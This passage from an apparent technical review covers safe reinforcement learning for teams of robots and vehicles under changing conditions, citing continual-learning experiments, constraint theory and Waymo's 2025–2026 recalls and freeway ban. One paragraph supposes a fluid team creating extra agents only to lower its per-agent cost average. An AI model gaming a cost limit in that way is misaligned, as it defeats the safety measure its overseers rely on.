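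In another test, the number of prey varied between 20 and 80. The flexible team grew when there were more prey and performed about as well as the best fixed team for each number of prey. Agents could also learn which kind of teammate to add. In a foraging game, three of the four algorithms learned to add exactly one agent, of the stronger of two types, which was the way to collect all the food with the fewest resources.

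Most of these newcomers used the same policy as their creators, so they were easy to work with. The exception was a small maze where agents with separate policies learned to create a partner only when the direct route was closed.

### Training among many kinds of traffic

Sharma and colleagues also varied the team's initial and maximum size across training episodes. They explain that without this variety, learning often gets stuck with a team that is far too small or too large.

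Varied training can also be the main method. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) applies this approach to driving. In its simulator, Gigaflow, the vehicles vary and a policy learns by self-play, which means that the other road users also follow learned policies. A policy trained this way does not need a procedure for each new vehicle type, provided the type resembles something in its training.

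But a designer has to choose the range of vehicles in advance, and self-play can leave out driving styles that the learned policies never adopt. Vehicles that learn together may settle on conventions that outsiders do not share, such as which vehicle goes first at a narrow gap. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their agents with teammates from separate training runs of the same algorithm, though a rival company's cars could differ much more.

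### Rewards without cost limits

PLATO, TANDEM, MOHITO, the Shapley method, fluid-agent learning and Xu's bandit algorithms have no explicit safety constraints. They maximise reward, or minimise the reward lost, and a team can earn a high reward despite failures. In the *PLATO* experiments, putting out a fire of size 2 earned 4 points and letting one burn out cost 4. A team could therefore score 8 by putting out two such fires and losing none, or by putting out three and losing one.

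To prevent collisions, a team could run these policies behind a filter such as the Backup-Horizon CBF, whose guarantee does not depend on how the policies were trained. The filter would check the movements a robot makes to carry out its chosen task.

A limit on average cost is harder to add, because someone has to decide how it changes with the size of the team. Suppose a factory allows 0.01 collisions per robot per month, and eight robots cause 0.096 in total, or 0.012 each. If the factory adds two robots and the total rises to 0.1, the average falls to 0.01 and the team is within its limit, even though there are more collisions. A fixed limit for the whole team would prevent this, but each new robot would then leave the others a smaller share of the allowed collisions. In a fluid team, where agents can create others, a limit per agent could even encourage the team to create agents just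 to lower its average.

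## How can agents adapt to changed dynamics without breaking or forgetting their limits?

PLATO and TANDEM were never tested on a robot whose abilities change while it works. But brakes wear, loads vary and roads get wet, so the same action then has a different result. For example, a payload that makes a robot a quarter heavier lengthens its stopping distance by a quarter if its braking force stays the same.

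The changeover is the time from such a change until the agents have adapted to it. A person or a system first has to detect the change. The agents should then act cautiously while they relearn what no longer works. They also have to keep what still holds, because the earlier conditions will return when the road dries or the robot puts its load down.

Acting cautiously is quicker than noticing the change or relearning because it needs no learning. A car whose braking has fallen from 5 to 4 m/s² keeps its old stopping distance if it drives at 13.4 m/s instead of 15, and an operator can enter the lower braking figure in the car's safety filter.

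### Sixty failures a day

Suppose 3,000 vehicles each pass a newly slippery junction once a day, and 2 per cent of them fail to stop at the line. The fleet then has 60 failures a day, or 600 in total if the problem takes ten days to fix.

Lowering the speed limit early prevents most of these failures. If the operator notices the problem after one day and cuts the failure rate to 0.2 per cent by lowering the limit, there will be 60 + 9 × 6 = 114 failures over the ten days. Each further day of delay adds 54 failures.

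An operator that pools its fleet's data would notice the change quickly. If the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent, it sees 60 failures a day instead of the expected three. A single vehicle has much less data. Even at 2 per cent, more than half of the vehicles would pass the junction for 30 days without failing once.

Pooling helps less when a change, such as brake wear, affects only one vehicle. That vehicle could compare the braking it requests with the braking it gets, but gentle stops at 2 m/s² look the same whether its maximum is 5 or 4 m/s². Only a hard stop or a deliberate brake test would show the difference.

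Research on relearning mostly skips this step. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* assumes the agent is told when conditions change, and leaves imperfect detection as an open question. It suggests that subtle changes will be harder to detect but require less adaptation. That may be true of average performance, but the worn brakes are a counterexample for safety, since they make no difference until the car has to stop in an emergency.

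### Running with missing legs

Neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Safe continual reinforcement learning tries to prevent this while keeping the agent within its safety limits. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, tested this approach on two simulated robots, a "half-cheetah" with two legs and an "ant" with four.

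The robots earned reward for running forwards and incurred a cost whenever they exceeded a speed limit. After every million training steps, the researchers removed legs or put them back. The half-cheetah started intact, lost its back leg, was repaired, lost its front leg, and so on for eight million steps. The speed limit stayed the same throughout.

Coursey and colleagues compared three algorithms. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is the single-agent counterpart of MACPO and has no mechanism against forgetting. The second combines proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm without cost limits, with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which makes it expensive to change the parts of the network that mattered before. With EWC, training minimises

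$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss under the new conditions, $\theta_i$ is one of the network's weights and $\theta^*_i$ is its value at the end of training under the old ones. $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old behaviour depended on that weight, and $\lambda$ (here 10) sets how much remembering counts. A weight with a large $F_i$ stays close to its old value, while the others are free to change.

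Safe EWC, the researchers' own method, also subtracts five times the cost from the reward. The table shows results for the intact half-cheetah, averaged over five training runs. Forgetting is the percentage of reward lost between the end of one intact period and the first episode of the next.

| Algorithm | Cost | Forgetting | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 787 | 46.6% | 2,034 |
| PPO with EWC | 25,044 | 26.1% | 4,690 |
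| Safe EWC | 680 | 19.6% | 2,693 |

Agents trained using PPO with EWC ran as fast as they could, regardless of the speed limit. Safe EWC had about the same cost as CPO and forgot less. On the intact ant, though, its cost was 323, compared with 874 for CPO, partly because Safe EWC learned slowly and the ant barely moved, which kept it under the speed limit.

Coursey and colleagues also tried milder changes, such as a different mass or friction, but found that the agent could learn a single policy that worked in every case. Varied training may therefore be enough for payloads and wet roads, and the agent would then have nothing to forget. However, a car policy that runs well on any surface may still leave too little room for an emergency stop on a wet one.

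### Remembering the limits as well as the task

The 2026 study extends this work to eight algorithms and gives the problem an exact definition. Let $\kappa$ stand for a set of conditions, such as a dry road, and let $\pi^*_\kappa$ be the best policy the agent found when it trained there. The present policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi}(s)\ge V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi^*_\kappa}(s)-\epsilon \quad\text{for all earlier conditions } \kappa,$$

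$$V^{C_j,(\kappa)}_{\pi}(s)\le d^{(\kappa)}_j \quad\text{for all earlier conditions and the present ones.}$$

$V$ is the expected reward from state $s$ onwards, $V^{C_j}$ is the expected cost of type $j$, $d_j$ is its limit, and $\epsilon$ is the loss of reward the designer tolerates. A car learning to drive in the wet must therefore stay safe on dry roads, even while it gets no practice on them.

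The hardest test in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* uses a robot arm. The arm trains for two million steps on each of three tasks, closing a tap, pushing a button and closing a drawer, and then repeats all three. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the safety cost is the mug's tilt in degrees.

| Algorithm | Success rate | Normalised forgetting | Cost |
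|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |

None of the algorithms combined success with safety. Those that completed most of their tasks kept knocking the mug over, and those with low costs seldom finished a task. The low-cost algorithms' low forgetting scores mean little, because an arm can't forget how to push a button if it never learned to. Costs also varied widely, with standard deviations above the mean for most algorithms.

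Switching tasks was particularly dangerous. CPO's costs jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. CPO had therefore lost safe behavior that it had already learned. Safe EWC's costs did not jump this way, but it was also doing much less.

CF-EWC is designed to preserve safe behaviour in particular. It estimates each weight's importance by dividing the contribution of each recorded action by one plus that action's cost, so training can more easily overwrite weights that were used mainly for unsafe actions. This did not reliably reduce violations. In the running tasks, where a step's cost is either 0 or 1, an unsafe step still counts half as much as a safe one. Making unsafe behaviour easier to forget also gives the agent no incentive to learn safer behaviour.

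The larger study also casts doubt on how much EWC contributed. On the half-cheetah, normalised forgetting was 0.242 for PPO both with and without EWC, and 0.588 for CPO, so CPO's underlying learning method may explain much of its forgetting. CPPO-PID, a version of PPO that adjusts its cost penalty automatically, also scored 0.242 and had low costs without any mechanism for remembering. Neither study trained PPO with Safe EWC's cost penalty but without EWC, so it is unclear how much of Safe EWC's success is due to the penalty alone.

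The penalty also has to be subtracted from the reward. Adding the recorded cost to the training loss instead gave results identical, to the last digit, to those of PPO with EWC and no penalty. The recorded cost does not depend on the network's weights, and adding a constant to the loss does not change training.

### Tightening the limits when learning may be too slow

Safe EWC acts on the policy and gives no extra protection during the changeover. Another approach is to identify the current conditions and adjust the safety constraints to match. Early examples include the context-aware method of Chen and others (2021), which Coursey and colleagues class as meta-learning, and Grbic and Risi's meta-learned safety critic. Such training on many situations helps most when the new conditions resemble some of them.

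LILAC+, from May 2026, also forecasts how conditions will change. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, tested it on a simulated car merging onto a motorway. LILAC+ describes the context by traffic density, how aggressive other drivers are, and noise in the car's sensors. It uses the current context and a forecast to set three kinds of constraint.

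Context-based constraints set the required gaps, closing speeds and times to collision. If the forecast is for denser traffic, the car must keep a larger gap before the traffic arrives.

Adaptation-speed constraints compare how fast the context is likely to change with how fast the agent can cope:

$$\rho_t=\frac{v^{\text{req}}_t}{v^{\text{cap}}_t+\epsilon}.$$

The required speed $v^{\text{req}}$ is the size of the predicted change divided by the number of steps until it happens. Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For $v^{\text{cap}}$, LILAC+ uses the largest recent change after which its safety layer found acceptable actions again without an emergency fallback. If the context is predicted to change by 6 units in ten steps, the required speed is 0.6 per step. If the agent can cope with only 0.4, the ratio of $v^{\text{req}}$ to $v^{\text{cap}}$ is 1.5, and LILAC+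 tightens the constraints whenever this ratio is above 1.

Soft-to-hard constraints turn a cost budget for the whole run into a limit for the next action. Leaving out another tiny constant against division by zero, the limit is

$$\tau_t=\frac{B_t}{N_t\,\big(1+\beta\,\max\{\rho_t-1,\,0\}+\alpha R_t\big)},$$

where $B_t$ is what remains of the budget, $N_t$ is the number of steps left, $R_t$ is the predicted risk, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps and no predicted risk, each action may cost up to 0.1. If $\rho_t$ rises to 1.5 and $\beta$ is 2, the limit falls to 0.05. The car may take an action only if it satisfies all three kinds of constraint.

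Under strong changes in traffic, the unconstrained car averaged 165.10 violations and a reward of 177.56. Fixed constraints reduced the violations to 4.76 and the reward to 119.48, while LILAC+, which uses adaptive constraints, had 1.55 violations and a reward of 109.70. Fixed constraints therefore achieved most of the improvement, and adaptive constraints removed about two thirds of the remaining violations while lowering the reward by another 8 per cent. The standard deviation of LILAC+'s violations was only 0.01, which is too small for whole-number counts that average 1.55, so each run's figure is presumably an average over several episodes.

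The experiment hardly tests detection, because the detector reads the context directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer from its sensors that other drivers had become more aggressive. Forecasting also works better for changes like rain, which a weather service can announce an hour ahead, than for sudden failures like a burst brake line. And $v^{\text{cap}}$ records changes that the agent has already survived, so it may be of little use for a new kind of change.

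In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Tomashevskiy tested the adaptation-speed idea on its own, with a context that a network inferred from recent driving. In the 1,000 steps after a change of traffic, violations occurred in 6.9 per cent of steps without the method and 4.4 per cent with it. But the traffic had an even chance of changing at every step, so each window of 1,000 steps contained about 500 further changes. Without the method, the violation rate was just as high 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change as immediately after it. The figures therefore show that the method made driving in erratic traffic safer, but not how a car recovers from one lasting change. Tomashevskiy also does not fully report how well the cars still did their task.

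### A budget for change

Theory offers a way to measure how much change an algorithm can tolerate. Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, let the rewards, the constraints and the transition function all change from one episode to the next, as long as the total change stays within a variation budget. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, define the part of this budget for the transition function as

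$$B_p=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{x,a}\big\|P_{k,h}(\cdot\mid x,a)-P_{k+1,h}(\cdot\mid x,a)\big\|_1,$$

where $K$ is the number of episodes, $H$ is the number of steps in each, and $x$ and $a$ are the state and the action. The norm adds up how much the probability of each possible outcome has changed. If the chance of stopping at the line falls from 99.9 to 98 per cent, two outcomes each change by 0.019, which uses 0.038 of the budget per step. A change that lasts for years counts only once, when it happens. The budgets for rewards and constraints work the same way, and $B$ is the sum of all three.

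The algorithms deal with change by starting afresh at regular intervals, because old data may be misleading. If they restart too often, they never have enough data. If they wait too long, they rely on stale data. The resulting bounds reflect this compromise. In one of the settings that Ding and Lavaei analyse, with a finite number of states, both the regret and the constraint violation grow at most in proportion to

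$$K^{2/3}\,(B+B_*)^{1/3},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the size of the problem. Regret is measured here against the best policy for each episode, and $B_*$ measures how much that best policy changes over time. The guarantee assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare in every episode.

If the number of episodes rises from 1,000 to 8,000 while the total change stays the same, the bound becomes four times as large, so the permitted violation per episode halves. With continual wear, the total change also grows eightfold, so the bound grows eightfold and the permitted violation per episode stays the same. The theory therefore guarantees that agents will eventually adapt if the change stops, but gives no such guarantee if it continues.

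Regular restarts also discard knowledge that is still valid. The main algorithm of Wei and colleagues discards all its value estimates every $K^{0.6}/B^{2/3}$ episodes. With 100,000 episodes, it restarts every 1,000 episodes if the budget is 1 and every 250 if the budget is 8. If the road dries, the algorithm has to relearn how to drive on dry roads.

The method also needs the budget in advance, although nobody knows how much a fleet's brakes will wear. Wei and colleagues therefore developed versions that don't need the budget but have a weaker bound on regret.

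### Why a bounded total still permits violations

A bound on total violations still allows them all to happen at the start. The fleet in the example could have 600 failures in the first ten days and none afterwards. Its average over three years would be about half a failure a day and still falling, but that would not reduce the harm to the people involved in those failures.

The usual measure is more lenient still, because it lets good episodes make up for bad ones. If the cost limit is 1 per day and an agent incurs 3 per day for ten days, it is 20 over the limit, but twenty days with no cost bring the excess back to zero. Ding and Lavaei justify this with examples such as energy systems, where supply and demand may only need to balance in the long run, but later safe episodes do not undo a collision.

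Wei and colleagues prove "zero constraint violation" only in this sense, and only when the number of episodes is large enough. For a toy problem with ten states, two actions, five steps per episode and a safety margin of 1, their formula requires roughly $10^{51}$ episodes. The algorithm may well do better in practice than the proof shows, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a fleet's first few years.

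More recent work often uses positive violation, which counts only the episodes over the limit, so episodes under the limit can't offset them. In the example, the positive violation would be 20 and stay there. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) proves that the average positive violation tends to zero if the constraints vary randomly around fixed averages. If the constraints can change arbitrarily, the guarantee covers only the lenient measure, and the agent's reward is compared with a fraction of the best possible reward.

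Some retreat of this kind is unavoidable. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) cites a 2009 proof that, when constraints change arbitrarily, no algorithm can ensure that average regret and average violation both tend to zero. It also describes a 2025 result for bandits in which positive violation grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}+C$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $C$ measures the amount of change.

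The measure $C$ in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) adds up, over all episodes, how far conditions are from a fixed reference. If an average cost rises permanently by 0.1 halfway through 10,000 episodes, this uses 0.1 of a variation budget, but $C$ is at least 500, because the episodes before the rise, after it, or both differ from the reference. A bound that depends on $C$ is therefore useful for brief disturbances, such as a wet afternoon, but much less useful for permanent changes, such as a heavier vehicle. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) gives guarantees against the best choice at each moment without needing to know the rate of change in advance, but it too is limited to bandits.

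### When several agents adapt at once

The experiments and theorems in this section all involve a single learning agent. The car in LILAC+ drives among other cars, but it is the only one that learns.

If eight robots adapt to a wet floor together, the variation budget no longer describes only the floor. Robot 3's own transition function $P_3$ also shifts whenever its seven colleagues learn. At each step of an episode,

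$$\|P_3'-P_3\|_1\;\le\;\sum_{j\ne 3}\max_s\|\pi_j'(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_j(\cdot\mid s)\|_1,$$

where the primes mark the functions after an update and the floor itself has not changed in between. If each colleague moves 5 per cent of its probability from one action to another, its term is 0.1 and the bound is 0.7. Ten such updates can use up to 7 units of robot 3's budget for each step of an episode, or 700 units if an episode has 100 steps. Robot 3's own learning uses up its colleagues' budgets in turn, so nobody can fix the budget before learning starts, as Ding and Lavaei's theorem requires.

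Identifying a change also becomes harder. If robot 3 has more near misses at its corner, the floor may be slippery or robot 5 may have learned to drive faster. Robot 3 should brake earlier in the first case, but in the second it might be better for robot 5 to slow down.

Memory also becomes less reliable. EWC preserves what worked for Robot 3 on the dry floor, but by the time the floor dries again, the other robots will have changed and Robot 3's old behavior will no longer suit them.

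The robots could learn in turn, as in MACPO, so that the others' behavior stays fixed while each one adapts. But if every robot needs a day, the last one starts a week after the floor got wet. Identical cars in a fleet can more easily adapt together by sharing one policy trained on their pooled experience, which is closer to training a single learner. Robots in a mixed group could all learn at once behind a filter such as the Backup-Horizon CBF, provided somebody has already given the filter the lower braking figure for a wet floor.

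## What happens when traffic rules change or road conditions fall outside what was learned?

A new traffic rule changes what a vehicle is allowed to do but not how it moves, as a wet floor does for a robot. If a city lowers a speed limit, its cars brake and steer as before, and the Backup-Horizon CBF still prevents collisions without any new figures. But it contains no traffic rules, so it won't make the cars drive more slowly, and the new limit has to reach them in some other way.

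### A rule as a cost, an input or a formula

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off. A city might at first require only cars travelling in the same direction as the bus to stop, then change the rule to include oncoming cars.

One option is to give the policy a penalty of 1 for each illegal pass during training. Engineers can extend the definition of an illegal pass in minutes, but the policy was trained with no penalty for driving past an oncoming bus, so it needs more training. School buses are also rare. If one simulated trip in 1,000 includes a stopped bus, 100,000 trips provide only 100 encounters, so the engineers would have to add more buses to the simulator. They would then have to test the whole policy again, because retraining can change how it drives in other situations. Even with a limit on the expected penalty, the policy could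 still make occasional illegal passes.

A constraint-conditioned policy, $\pi(a\mid s,z)$, instead receives the rules in force as an input, $z$. Here $z$ could have two entries, one for cars behind the bus and one for oncoming cars. The old rule is $(1,0)$ and the new one is $(1,1)$. If training included both values, the operator can send the new one to every car without retraining the policy. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the cost limit itself as the input. In simulation, its policies adapted to limits that they had not trained on.

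A new cost limit is a number that usually lies between or near limits seen in training, but a new kind of rule may resemble nothing in the training data. If the network has no input for oncoming cars, for example, engineers have to retrain it. Even with the right input, the network isn't guaranteed to follow the rule.

Fleets need to train for the changeover between rules. If some cars receive the new rule before others, a car may stop for an oncoming bus when the car behind was trained on traffic that doesn't stop there. A braking filter would prevent a collision if both cars run it, but the policies would handle the mismatch better if training had sometimes given neighbouring cars different values of $z$.

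The third option is to write the rule as a formula that a planner or filter checks before the car acts. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events, and Eappen and colleagues used one version of it to specify tasks for teams of agents. The old bus rule could be

$$\mathbf{G}\big[(a\land b\land d)\rightarrow(\lnot p\;\mathbf{W}\;\lnot a)\big].$$

Here $a$ means that the stop arm is out, $b$ that the car can still stop before reaching the bus, $d$ that the car and bus are travelling in the same direction, and $p$ that the car passes the bus. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times", and $\mathbf{W}$ means that the car must not pass while the arm stays out. $b$ is necessary because a car travelling at 15 m/s cannot stop in time if the arm comes out when the bus is 10 m away.

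The engineers delete $d$ to extend the rule to oncoming cars. Without retraining, the planner then rejects any path that passes an oncoming bus illegally. The policy may keep proposing such paths until it learns not to. The check works only if the cameras recognise the stop arm.

Rules can also contradict each other. If one rule tells cars to stop for a bus and another tells them not to obstruct it, a car that stops on a narrow street may break the second rule by obeying the first. The planner then needs a ranking of the rules. A new rule can forbid the backup manoeuvre itself, for example by banning stops on a level crossing. Planners therefore have no universal fallback for obeying traffic rules, as they do with braking for avoiding collisions.

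### Two old rules and one new prediction

Two of the rules that Waymo's cars follow came into conflict in autumn 2025, although the law had not changed. The software makes the cars stop for school buses, but also keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how the software predicts the behavior of other road users. Some cars that had slowed or stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo gave this explanation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

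Both rules already existed. The fault appeared only when a changed prediction triggered one of them at the wrong time, so engineers who tested each rule separately could have missed it.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The company sent out a permanent fix between 5 and 17 November. In December it recalled all 3,067 affected vehicles, although they already had the new software. Waymo told NHTSA of 12 related police citations and no collisions.

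Waymo's filing lists no interim restriction, although the school district in Austin, Texas, had asked the company to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the district had documented 19 illegal passes, including one in which a student was still in the road. On 24 November, NHTSA's Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to.

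Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the fix. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for an oncoming school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This preliminary account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

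On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the new software, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

A lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations, because police issue a citation only if someone reports the pass and they act on the report. But the later incidents do not prove that the November software failed to correct the original fault. The January pass had a different immediate cause, which no change to the ranking of the two rules would have removed.

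### When every car asks for help

Remote assistants were also a bottleneck during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, when traffic lights across much of the city went dark. Drivers have to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's cars already had this rule. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars asked a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The sudden increase in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

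Asking for help at a dark signal is a careful choice for one car, but it can block a city when 300 cars do it at once. Suppose each car drives for three minutes between requests, and 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per answer. The assistants can answer 40 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer only every 7.5 minutes and spends 4.5 of those minutes waiting. On average, 180 of the 300 cars are stopped at junctions.

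As an interim measure, Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park. For the longer term, it said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars would receive the rule as an input, because their own cameras cannot establish from one dark signal that the whole area has lost power.

### Water that the car had detected

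Flooding physically changes driving conditions, because a car in deep water may float or lose its grip. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in and was swept away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (2026).

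Detecting the danger was therefore not enough. Slowing down is sensible on a wet road, but in a flood the only safe choice may be to stop.

Waymo introduced an interim restriction the same day, using weather-related controls and new maps to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles with two generations of its driving system. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on 6 May. In its acknowledgement of the recall, NHTSA marked the remedy as not supplied and asked for an amended report.

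Despite the restriction, cars could still reach some flooded streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway work zones at least 13 times in April and May 2026. The first six cases were in Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way, and the company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

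Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) was that the cars had failed to recognise the work zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second reason is another conflict between things the software was supposed to do. Swerving away from a hazard can be correct on an open road but dangerous if it takes the car into a lane with workers in it.

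The permanent fix made the cars better at recognizing work zones, gave those zones higher priority and made the cars slow down if they might be inside one. Waymo also improved how the cars handle planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway service in its other markets too.

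Waymo then filed two more recalls (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026). The one for closed freeway lanes had no remedy yet. The other followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The Waymo car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall by 6 November. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

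An officer's signal is a traffic rule that applies for a few seconds at one junction, so no map contains it and no operator can send it in advance. The car also has to remember the signal, because an order to stop still applies when a passing truck hides the officer. In temporal logic, this is another "until" condition, which requires the car to wait until the officer waves it on.

### California's rules for cars without drivers

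The DMV's order followed rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The rules allow it to restrict part of a company's driverless service and allow the police to cite the company for its cars' traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). A 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, is the basis for the citations. A driverless car has no driver to ticket, so the officer issues a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

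The same law lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. Such an order changes the rules within minutes, too quickly for retraining, so the company has to send it to the cars as a map change or another input they can already handle.

The freeway ban stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

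### What a smaller operating domain can do

A vehicle's operating domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is allowed to drive. When a policy fails under certain conditions, an operator can exclude those conditions from the domain without changing the policy. The recall filings show that this can be much faster than a permanent fix.

| Problem | First event in the filing | Interim restriction | Permanent fix on all vehicles |
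|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None listed | After 56 days |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Not ready when Waymo filed, after 16 days |
| Freeway work zones | 11 April 2026 | In April, then again from 19 May | After 79 days |

An operator can apply a restriction to every type of vehicle, but only if it can describe the dangerous conditions and knows where they are. A map made the day before can show planned road works, but not cones that a crew put out ten minutes ago. If the operator can't locate the work zones, it has to keep its cars off the whole freeway, as Waymo did in May.

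Cars also need enough time to leave a road before it becomes unsafe. Suppose a storm makes a freeway unsuitable for a car that is driving at 100 km/h, 3 km from the next exit. The car needs 108 seconds to reach the exit, so the restriction has to take effect almost two minutes before the road becomes dangerous. Otherwise the car must drive on in forbidden conditions or stop on the freeway. The problem resembles recursive feasibility, in that a car should enter a road only if it will be able to leave in time.

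Lifting a restriction is the hardest decision. Waymo lifted restrictions twice in 2026, once after introducing measures aimed at closed ramps and once after a software fix, and both times its cars entered closed lanes again. The measures introduced after the events in Phoenix may have worked for ramp signs, but cars in the Bay Area entered closed lanes another way.

In each of these fleet-wide updates, people at Waymo identified the problem, decided what to restrict and sent the same changes to all the affected vehicles. None of the updates is known to have involved multi-agent learning, but they show problems it would have to handle, including conflicting rules and conditions that nobody thought to include in training.

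### How safe are the cars overall?

Waymo usually replies to criticism by saying that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. In December 2025 it claimed 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries in the cities where it operates, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR reported that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* supported the claim that the cars are safer than people. By November 2026 the company was claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Waymo also described the freeway events as "largely isolated incidents".

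The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company also put more cars on the road.

The crash figures and the recalls are compatible. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash rate, and neither did the 13 work-zone events if nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. Rare conditions also have little effect on an average over all miles. If 1 mile in 10,000 runs past a work zone, the crash rate there could be a hundred times the average and raise the overall rate by only about 1 per cent.

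Human drivers break these rules too. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Each of those drivers made a separate mistake, but the September 2025 fault was in the software of all 3,067 cars.

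## What changes when a robot is added to a warehouse or factory?

A warehouse operator usually controls every robot on the floor, whereas Waymo shares public roads with vehicles it doesn't control. That control makes collisions between robots much easier to prevent. But adding a robot can still bring work to a halt, and the new robot may need more room to stop than the floor's safety equipment allows for.

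### Reserving cells on the floor

*Late Autumn* (2026) lists several kinds of warehouse robots: low drive units that carry whole shelves to human pickers (Amazon and Geek+), robots that run on a grid above stacked bins (AutoStore), and robots that work beside the pickers (Locus Robotics).

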